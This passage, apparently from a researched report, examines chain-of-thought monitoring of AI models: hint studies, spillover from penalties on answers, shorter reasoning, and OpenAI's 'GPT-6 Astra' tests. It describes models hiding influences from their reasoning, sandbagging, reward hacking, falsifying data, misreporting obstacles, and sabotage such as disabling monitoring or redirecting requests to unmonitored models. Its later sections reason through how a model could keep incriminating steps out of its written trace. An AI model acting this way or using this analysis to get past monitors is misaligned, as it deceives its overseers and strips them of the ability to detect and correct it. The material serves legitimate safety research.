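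Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. Nobody had penalised the models for mentioning this shortcut, but the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that they often wrote false justifications for those answers instead.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated it on DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the earlier rate. The paper suggests that its hints were more explicit, its judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model itself may have changed. Even so, about a quarter of the answers influenced by a hint did not acknowledge it.

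Guessing can also make a model look less open than it is. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard multiple-choice questions twice, without any clue. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second attempt had included a clue, a researcher might have attributed those 16 answers to it and blamed the model for not mentioning it. In later work, Anthropic corrected for guessing but assumed that a model guesses evenly among all the options. A model that has ruled out two of four options will guess correctly half the time.

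### Can an unmentioned hint shape the written steps?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a hint and still reflect how the model reached its answer. A short text can't record everything that happens in a large network, so they consider many of these traces incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Researchers took reasoning traces that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. They counted a trace as faithful if this changed the model's answer, because the written reasoning had then mattered. By this measure, more than 20% of the traces were faithful in many settings, and up to 72% were in one test of larger models.

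They also measured how much of a hint's effect passed through the text. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 when it sees the plain question and its original reasoning. The researchers can then change one thing at a time:

- They add the hint but keep the original reasoning. The probability rises to 0.30, so the hint's direct effect is 0.20.
- They remove the hint but substitute the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. The probability is now 0.35, so the effect through the text is 0.25.

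When the hint was a professor's opinion, the text written after it made the hinted answer more likely, although the text didn't mention the hint. This effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. Results were less consistent in other cases. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the text written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

The language model they used to judge whether a trace mentioned the hint was unreliable, which weakens their evidence. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the traces that did, so some of the "silent" traces had mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that altered or removed reasoning, using only traces that contained no wording from the hint, and their conclusions held.

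They also sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 traces. But the measure can be high even when mentions are rare. If 4 of 40 traces mention a hint, a random set of 16 contains at least one of them 88% of the time. A monitor that reads one trace would find a mention only 10% of the time.

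This reply defends the trace as a partial explanation more than as a warning. If a hint steers the written argument without appearing in it, the argument does lead to the answer, but a monitor reading it would find a case for the hinted answer and no sign that the hint prompted it.

### Reasoning the model can't do without

A stronger reply is that monitoring can work with incomplete reasoning, as long as the reasoning reveals misbehaviour when the model can't misbehave without writing out its steps. Emmons and colleagues argued this in 2025, pointing out that earlier failures came from tasks the model could answer without a chain of thought.

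METR tested the idea that year with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems with whole-number answers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It kept only the problems a model had failed in all ten attempts, then added clues ranging from a plainly stated answer to a puzzle that took several steps to solve. A correct answer therefore almost certainly meant the model had used the clue.

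METR examined 21,272 attempts in which the model couldn't have understood the clue without writing out its steps. METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those might have been honest solutions.

METR also used another model to judge from the trace whether the answer came from a clue, without showing it the clue. This detector caught 99.3% of the answers that came from a clue and cleared 96.2% of the honest attempts. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial, because a trace that reaches the right answer without solving the problem looks suspicious. Professional testers spent 119 hours trying to make the models' reasoning less revealing. They succeeded with easy clues but not with hard ones, and the detector still caught the models.

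The detector's task was easier than a real monitor's would be. METR had told the models to use the clues, and this produced odd traces that were easy to recognise. The honest attempts came from different prompts, so the detector may have picked up on differences unrelated to the clues. METR expected the chain of thought to be much less reliable for simple behaviour, such as flattering a user or letting a job applicant's sex affect a decision.

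METR suggested making misbehaviour harder so that it requires written reasoning. For example, one model may be able to lie without writing anything down, but two copies questioned separately would have to settle on the same lie.

### Influences that bias necessary reasoning

A model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer but not to handle the particular thing a monitor is looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical records in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions based on details such as age, sex and laboratory results. They scored only cases in which the model gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought.

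They then removed one detail from the record. As in OpenAI's intervention tests, they used the change in results to calculate the minimum share of correct diagnoses that the detail had influenced.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses on average, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. Without reasoning, the model almost never reached these diagnoses, so it couldn't have produced them first and justified them afterwards.

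Bürger and colleagues tested where the influence entered by taking reasoning written without the detail and adding the detail only after the model had reached an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come from the detail biasing the reasoning as the model wrote it, which fits what Zaman and Srivastava found with hints.

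These results and METR's are compatible. METR's models had to work through a difficult clue step by step, and those steps appeared in the text, but a patient's sex can influence many small judgements without the model ever needing a separate step to consider it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when a model has to spend enough consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for, training hasn't taught the model to hide it, and the model can't easily disguise its wording. OpenAI found that the reasoning models it tested struggled to control their reasoning in this way.

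The medical experiment used harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often larger models hide dangerous influences. Its scoring would also give full marks to a model that claimed every detail in the record influenced it.

### Penalties on answers can spread to reasoning

In the experiments so far, models leave things out of their reasoning even when nobody grades it. Ordinary training can make this worse. In a 2025 talk, Korbak listed indirect effects of training as a threat to readable reasoning, separate from direct pressure on it.

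Penalizing a model's answer can also change its reasoning, an effect called spillover. The research note *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* studied this before the same researchers published *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on puzzles about which objects set off a detector. The model lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer, but not in its reasoning. In some runs, the word disappeared from the reasoning as well.

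Losing one word would barely hinder a monitor, so the researchers also used a version of the Largest Island environment in which the model could pass only by cheating. A language model judge penalised the explanations accompanying the model's commands if they mentioned reading the code that checked the answer. The judge never saw the reasoning or the commands. As training went on, the model mentioned reading that code less often in both its explanations and its reasoning, though it was still cheating.

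Models trained with this penalty had a pass rate 11 percentage points lower than models trained without it. In a run four times as long, the pass rate recovered to 87%, so the drop may not last. The researchers said the spillover was easy to produce. They got the word penalties to work on the first attempt, although the judge's instructions took a few tries. The experiments are small and don't show how strong the effect is in a frontier training run.

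The note proposes two causes. The same weights write both the reasoning and the answer, so training that discourages a phrase in one can discourage it in the other. The answer also depends on the reasoning before it, so training rewards reasoning that tends to lead to acceptable answers.

A numerical example shows how the second cause works. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, and admitting it in the answer lowers the reward by 0.5. If the model admits cheating 80% of the time after reasoning that discusses it openly, its average reward is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it admits cheating 20% of the time after reasoning that avoids the subject, its average reward is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Training therefore favours reasoning that avoids the subject, although no grader has read that reasoning.

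A grader that can recognise a hack from the model's commands or code can penalise the hack itself. If it notices hacks only when the model describes them, it penalises the description instead, which can also discourage the model from mentioning hacks in its reasoning.

### Separate models for thinking and answering

One remedy, proposed by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is to have one model write the reasoning and another write the answer. The researchers tried a simplified version on the detector puzzles. The word sometimes stayed in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs.

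Separating the models deals with the shared weights, but the thinking model is still rewarded when its text leads the answering model to write something acceptable. The researchers suggested a second change, leaving the penalty on the answer out of the training signal for the reasoning, so that only the answering model bears it. In the example above, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1, because the model completes the task either way. A commenter proposed a third option, giving the reasoning and the answers separate vocabularies.

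These remedies protect what a monitor can read, but they don't make the answers honest. In the runs with a judge, the model often claimed that it couldn't read the checking code while reading it in the same turn. With separate models, the thinking model might openly record reading the code while the answering model still told the user it couldn't, so someone would still have to read the reasoning to catch the false claim.

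### What shorter reasoning leaves out

Developers also shorten reasoning to save money. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this on three open models. One cut off any response that exceeded a fixed limit, another gave the model a target length in the prompt, and the third rewarded responses for being shorter than other responses to the same problem.

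They measured faithfulness by asking other models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without seeing its reasoning on the original question. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the reasoning provides. For example, if reading the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. One model's reasoning became about 70% shorter, and its score fell from 38.4% to around 21%.

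Most of the loss came from the models becoming less consistent. Before training, one model answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for almost everyone else, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training to a medium target length, its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but the model answered yes for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose, so no explanation of a single answer could be used to predict its other answers well.

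Monitors did better. When a model bent its advice towards a user's known opinions, even very short traces usually showed it, and the monitoring score never fell by more than 0.08. But when a medical question included a misleading remark about what most doctors believed, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models under the tightest length target.

With that target, the remark no longer appeared in some traces. In others, the model presented it as agreeing with its own medical argument, which gives a monitor little reason to suspect that the remark influenced the answer. For one model, these cases rose from 11% to 37% of the responses that followed the remark.

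The damage depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning ended up. To judge whether a length limit is safe, a developer should therefore compare each model with its earlier version. Even that comparison may miss some changes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to reason about their hacks in Chinese.

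### Reasoning copied from earlier models

As Redwood Research warned, a new model can also pick up bad reasoning habits by imitating text from an earlier one. If the earlier model learned to leave something out, a developer may not be able to tell, because the evidence is missing from that text. Keeping graders away from the new model's reasoning wouldn't restore what was left out.

A commenter on Redwood's review added that even good traces might cause trouble, because a model that imitates tidy reasoning may learn that its reasoning should look presentable and then leave out misconduct it would otherwise have mentioned. The commenter was unsure how much this matters in practice.

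Filtering the text may not be enough either. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which a model passed traits such as misalignment to another model through seemingly unrelated sequences of numbers. This happened only when the two models had started from the same weights, which may often be true of successive models from one developer.

Imitation can help as well. The newsletter reports that training models to acknowledge reward hacking in their reasoning reduced undetected hacking from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava caution that the tests closely resembled the training examples, so it isn't clear whether the training would carry over to other kinds of misconduct.

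### How much the rule protects by itself

A rule against grading reasoning protects most against misconduct that takes planning. A model that has to work out a theft over many steps will probably write those steps down, and the rule keeps graders from rewarding it for disguising them. To keep that protection, developers also need to limit spillover, length pressure and copying, which can all occur even if no grader sees the reasoning.

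The rule helps much less with influences that need no planning. If a model's diagnoses or hiring decisions depend on a person's sex, that influence may never appear in its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues used a better test. They changed that detail and checked whether the decision changed. This test works only for influences that someone has thought to check.

Ungraded reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the result, and two models from the same family may share blind spots. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, seeing the reasoning had nearly always helped monitors. Until developers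 know when it helps, they can run a second monitor that sees only the actions and let either one flag a violation.

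## Why did OpenAI's 2026 models become harder to monitor?

*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* appeared in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI, which had published the paper, released GPT-6 Astra, a model with much more control over its reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors could learn less from Astra's chain of thought than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was fairly confident that training had put no significant direct grading pressure on that reasoning. If OpenAI was right, reasoning can become harder to monitor even when a developer follows the rule against grading it.

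### Little control in March

The March study introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures controllability. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid a certain keyword or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

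OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models. The lowest score was 0.1%, and no current frontier model scored above 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was more than a year old by then, so OpenAI may not have counted it as current.

The models followed similar instructions much better in their final outputs than in their reasoning, scoring 37.8% to 69.3% on outputs according to The Decoder. They also often noticed that they were failing. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 remarked in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

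Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores for controlling their reasoning by up to four percentage points. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning lowered the scores. When researchers trained a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, on mathematics, its score fell by more than a factor of ten. That suggested further training might keep reasoning hard for models to control, but OpenAI said it didn't understand why control was low or whether it would stay low. It recommended using the test as an early warning.

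### Astra's control over its reasoning

OpenAI found that, in reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The models' control over their reasoning increased on all three sets of questions and for all eight kinds of instruction.

OpenAI compared traces of similar length because models can control short ones more easily. Suppose two models each control 60% of their short traces and 20% of their long ones. If one writes short traces 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, their overall scores are 52% and 28%, even though they are equally good at each length. Astra tends to write short traces, so a simple average would have exaggerated its advantage.

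A model can control some features of its written reasoning without making a monitor's job harder. In one example, Astra alternated capital and lowercase letters while it worked through a physics problem, but a monitor can still read every step. In another, Astra had to identify an official from his nickname while thinking about something else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A monitor would learn nothing from that trace, because Astra didn't need written reasoning to answer.

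The earlier scores may also have understated how well models could control their reasoning. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its reasoning discussing whether and how to obey the instruction, and ended up breaking it. A model with that habit would fail the test even if it could have controlled its reasoning by starting differently. *The First Few Tokens Matter* warns that low scores on controllability benchmarks can give developers unwarranted confidence. Part of the jump to 60.9% may therefore come from a change in how models respond to such instructions rather than a new ability.

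### What monitors missed in ordinary tests

OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra without asking it to hide anything. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and showed it only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or all three.

When the monitor could read only the reasoning, it scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths. It also scored lower on Astra when it saw everything, but higher when it saw only actions and outputs. Astra's traces were still useful, because monitors that could read reasoning did substantially better on these tests than monitors that couldn't.

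Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its traces were much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the monitorability gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. A developer could therefore recover some monitorability by having the model reason at greater length, and the extra compute this requires is a form of the monitorability tax.

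Even with longer reasoning traces, Astra remained harder to monitor in some tests. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Monitorability also stayed lower in a test of destructive actions. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol said more plainly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI found Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with more motivated reasoning, but didn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

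The better results from watching actions don't fully make up for this. Some of the gain was real, because Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion or a hint more often. But in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI did not find that Astra was any less intent on hiding them. In two other tests, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol.

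### When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors

Tests that instruct a model to evade monitoring measure what it can do when it tries, which may differ from what it does in normal use. In OpenAI's main test of this kind, Astra had to complete a real coding task while secretly sabotaging a copy of one of the company's services, for example by disabling monitoring or deploying an unapproved version of a model. OpenAI removed the sabotage instructions from the record before showing it to a monitor.

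Astra evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning much more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its advantage was greatest when the instructions explained the sabotage step by step and when it used little reasoning effort. With step-by-step instructions, the model doesn't have to plan the sabotage itself, so it has less to write in its reasoning.

Monitors with access to actions did much better. Astra's evasion rate was close to zero when OpenAI used a monitor that had access to everything and was set to allow many false alarms. Against the system OpenAI uses in practice, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-level alert, which pages the security team. A lower-level alert might still have recorded the sabotage, but staff would have responded less urgently.

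The news site Forkast reports that when Astra was instructed to evade a monitor that read only its chain of thought, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion varied widely with the task and the reasoning effort, so this figure isn't a general detection rate for Astra.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on evaluations, was harder to catch than sabotage. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag without revealing it, Astra evaded even monitors designed to detect sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Watching the model's actions helps less here because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

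OpenAI also saw some attempts at evasion without an instruction to evade. In one evaluation, telling Astra about the monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which was occasionally enough to escape a monitor that read only the reasoning. OpenAI didn't see this in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Is the danger limited to simple misconduct?

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside text about something else. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems to solve secretly alongside its main task, and a monitor that saw everything and was looking for unrelated mathematics always found the extra work. OpenAI inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that Astra can carry out without a chain of thought.

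That inference may be too optimistic, because a task can require written reasoning even if the incriminating part doesn't. Suppose a job has 40 steps, two of which would reveal sabotage, and a model can do each step silently 90% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. It would do all 40 silently with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. But it could write out the 38 harmless steps and do only the other two silently, which would work with probability 0.9², or 81%. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because its hidden task required the reasoning that the monitor was looking for.

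Models can also do increasingly more without writing out their reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in writing, the model completed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought had increased about tenfold. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. The institute had little time for testing and noted that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, so the true increase may be smaller.

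Even modest progress at completing single steps without written reasoning would matter for longer schemes. If a model's success rate on each such step rose from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing nine in a row would rise from 39% to 91%. Models might then no longer need to write down their plans for hacks that once required it.

### Fewer violations, as far as monitors could tell

OpenAI released Astra despite these findings because it judged the model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Its evidence included a simulation built from 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation, had both models produce the next turn, and used a monitor to look for misconduct. Severity 3 misconduct is behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without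 permission.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where reasoning showed awareness of a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53% fewer serious flags (34 versus 73). Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about √(34 + 73), or 10, so it is unlikely to explain a difference of 39. Flags for deception and reward hacking also fell, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent.

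But OpenAI counted violations with a monitor, and the model had become harder to monitor. If both models committed serious violations equally often, the monitor must have caught Astra's only 47% as often as GPT-5.6 Sol's, for example 37% of them instead of 80%. This seems unlikely for deleted data or disabled safeguards, which leave evidence in a model's actions. It is more plausible for deception, where a monitor may need to see the model's reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake.

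Astra might also have behaved better because it suspected a test. It still had about 57% fewer serious flags when tasks where either model mentioned this suspicion were excluded, so written suspicions don't explain the improvement. But a model that writes less may also mention fewer of its suspicions. In a later OpenAI study of six models, reported by Exame, models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts in one evaluation, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of attempts in real Codex use.

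Outside testers found that Astra had improved but still misbehaved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that low rates like this were weak evidence about Astra's alignment because of the model's frequent test awareness. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly excluded it. OpenAI therefore has reasonable evidence that Astra misbehaves less often than its predecessor in many settings, but the company's monitors may underestimate how often it still does.

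### GPT-6.2 Astra and a misleading trace

The trend continued with OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company reported that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Its results on most alignment tests were similar, but it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work.

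In the simulation described earlier, the AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra. Giving the monitor GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning as well as its actions raised the share of violations it missed from 19% to 51%. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. According to Exame, the institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also prevented the institute from testing a monitor from another company, which might have shown whether the problem was the reasoning itself or a blind spot that the two Astra models shared.

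OpenAI's sabotage test suggests one way that reasoning could mislead a monitor. In one attempt, Astra redirected requests to a model that nobody was monitoring, but presented the change as a permitted test alongside genuine work. A monitor that could see everything accepted this explanation. Similar explanations in the reasoning might have led the institute's monitor to accept actions that it would otherwise have flagged. This is a guess, since OpenAI didn't explain the result.

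If a developer runs both kinds of monitor and lets either raise the alarm, a violation goes undetected only when both miss it. With the institute's figures, that would happen in at most 19% of cases, or about 10% (0.19 × 0.51) if the monitors made their mistakes independently. Two copies of the same model probably wouldn't, and the developer would also get false alarms from both.

### Recurrent depth

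Before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, sends a model's internal activity through some of its layers again before the model writes the next token. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers only once per token, so recurrent depth allows more computation between tokens without adding layers.

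Going through the layers more than once per token raises the number of dependent steps a model can complete before it has to write something down, a limit described by Korbak and colleagues. Suppose, as a simplification, that a problem takes 1,200 dependent steps and each layer can perform one. A model with 100 layers needs at least 12 passes, and it writes a token after each. If it goes through all its layers twice per token, it needs only six tokens. If it goes through them 12 times, it can finish the problem before it writes anything.

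How much this matters depends on the number of repetitions. After The Information's report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Because OpenAI never published GPT-4's design, outsiders can't convert that comparison into a number of layers or repetitions. Pachocki also said monitorability was declining for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture, the basic design of the network.

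OpenAI has put a limit on Astra's depth and denied that architecture explains the main trend. The claim that recurrent depth caused much of Astra's decline in monitorability is an inference based mostly on the timing and what the technique does. The Information's source didn't necessarily consider recurrent depth a significant problem for Astra.

Some researchers thought the alarm was exaggerated, because a small amount of repetition has an effect similar to adding layers, which developers have done for years, and a model that uses it still needs a chain of thought for hard problems. Greenblatt was more worried that, since repetition improves performance, developers could keep increasing it until a model does nearly all its reasoning internally. He said his team had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had reasoned mostly internally,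 investigators would have had to work from messages and actions, and he noted that some agents had already tried to falsify those records.

### The four factors in OpenAI's November study

In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported OpenAI's wider investigation of the causes. They didn't rely on monitorability scores alone but studied two proxies, the tasks a model can do without a chain of thought and its control over the chain of thought. They identified four factors:

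| Factor | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes also improve reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Model-generated data | Training on it can also increase that control |

Pretraining may be the hardest of these to change. Developers measure how well a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, does so by its perplexity:

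perplexity = exp(−average log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, and doing so generally makes a model more capable.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. It urges every leading developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI had done. The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity is the cause, since developers change much else between generations of models. But if it is, developers will struggle to improve pretraining without also reducing how much of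 their reasoning models need to write down.

The finding about reinforcement learning reverses what OpenAI had seen in March. OLMo had lost control over its reasoning during training, whereas Astra's control increased. But their training was very different, as OLMo practised only mathematics. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that modern models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between supervised output and private reasoning.

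This could produce spillover, in which training on outputs also changes the reasoning, even if no grader sees that reasoning. That would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that direct grading wasn't to blame. Pachocki also wrote that models were becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. OpenAI has not shown how much each factor contributed to Astra's 60.9%.

Training on model-generated text could also make models harder to monitor. If earlier models wrote their reasoning in a controlled or presentable way, a new model may learn to do the same. Redwood Research had raised a similar concern when it reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading. The November finding makes such copying more plausible, but a model that can control its wording doesn't necessarily have a habit of concealing its reasoning.

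The study also complicates OpenAI's earlier account of Astra. In September, the company was quite confident that architecture hadn't caused the unusual increase in controllability. In November, it reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. These claims can both be true, but OpenAI had also found that the two abilities tended to rise together, so an architectural change might affect controllability indirectly. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in their architecture.

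Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of their tests. Astra improved at both, but for another model, a high controllability score alone wouldn't be enough to conclude that monitoring had failed. Wang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more intelligent.

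### The dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 appeal to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring. Korbak also co-authored the November study, which notes that he worked on it while at OpenAI. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had raised concerns about the Hugging Face attack and about keeping AI systems understandable to the people who build and use them.

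Korbak, Balesni and Wang described different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak, whose role included coordinating with METR on its investigation of the attack, said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

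OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that its investigation confirmed that the three employees it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. After they published an open letter disputing this, OpenAI called their conduct a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The public statements don't show whose account is right. Understanding AI points out that this is a problem for outsiders, because OpenAI's remaining employees may be less willing to raise concerns if they doubt the company's explanation.

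According to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, the researchers want developers to preserve and improve chain-of-thought monitoring as models advance, and OpenAI also supports continuing this work. Pachocki wrote in his September essay that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Without details of OpenAI's architecture and training, outsiders can't judge how much performance the company would give up to slow that decline.

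### Monitoring actions and internal activity

OpenAI has responded by monitoring more of what its models do. With Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for customers, which takes significant computing power. The company had already extended this monitoring to all of Astra's tool use inside OpenAI, including in training and evaluations. The monitors read actions as well as reasoning, so they still have something to inspect when the reasoning trace is short or empty.

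Monitoring a model's actions works best when the actions are visibly harmful. OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning, but it expects less success with subtle sabotage of research or deliberate underperformance, which can look like honest mistakes. By the time an action is clearly harmful, it may also be too late to prevent the harm, whereas written reasoning can sometimes reveal a plan before the model acts.

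A model's internal activity might reveal some of the reasoning it no longer writes down. The monitoring system OpenAI tested on records of the Hugging Face attack already included probes of this activity. In Astra's system card, OpenAI said it was investigating monitoring of internal activity as an alternative to monitoring the chain of thought. It also mentioned confessions, in which a model reports its own misconduct, and training that encourages monitorability without encouraging concealment. None of these is an established replacement yet. A probe detects only the properties researchers have trained it to recognise, and confessions work only if the model reports honestly.

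OpenAI said it would not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It didn't specify the limit in that commitment, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra is to it. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI systems that improve themselves, wanted developers to agree on common limits, which The Stack quotes him as saying would help "avoid races to the bottom". Without an agreement, a developer that limits recurrent depth to keep reasoning readable could lose customers to one that doesn't.
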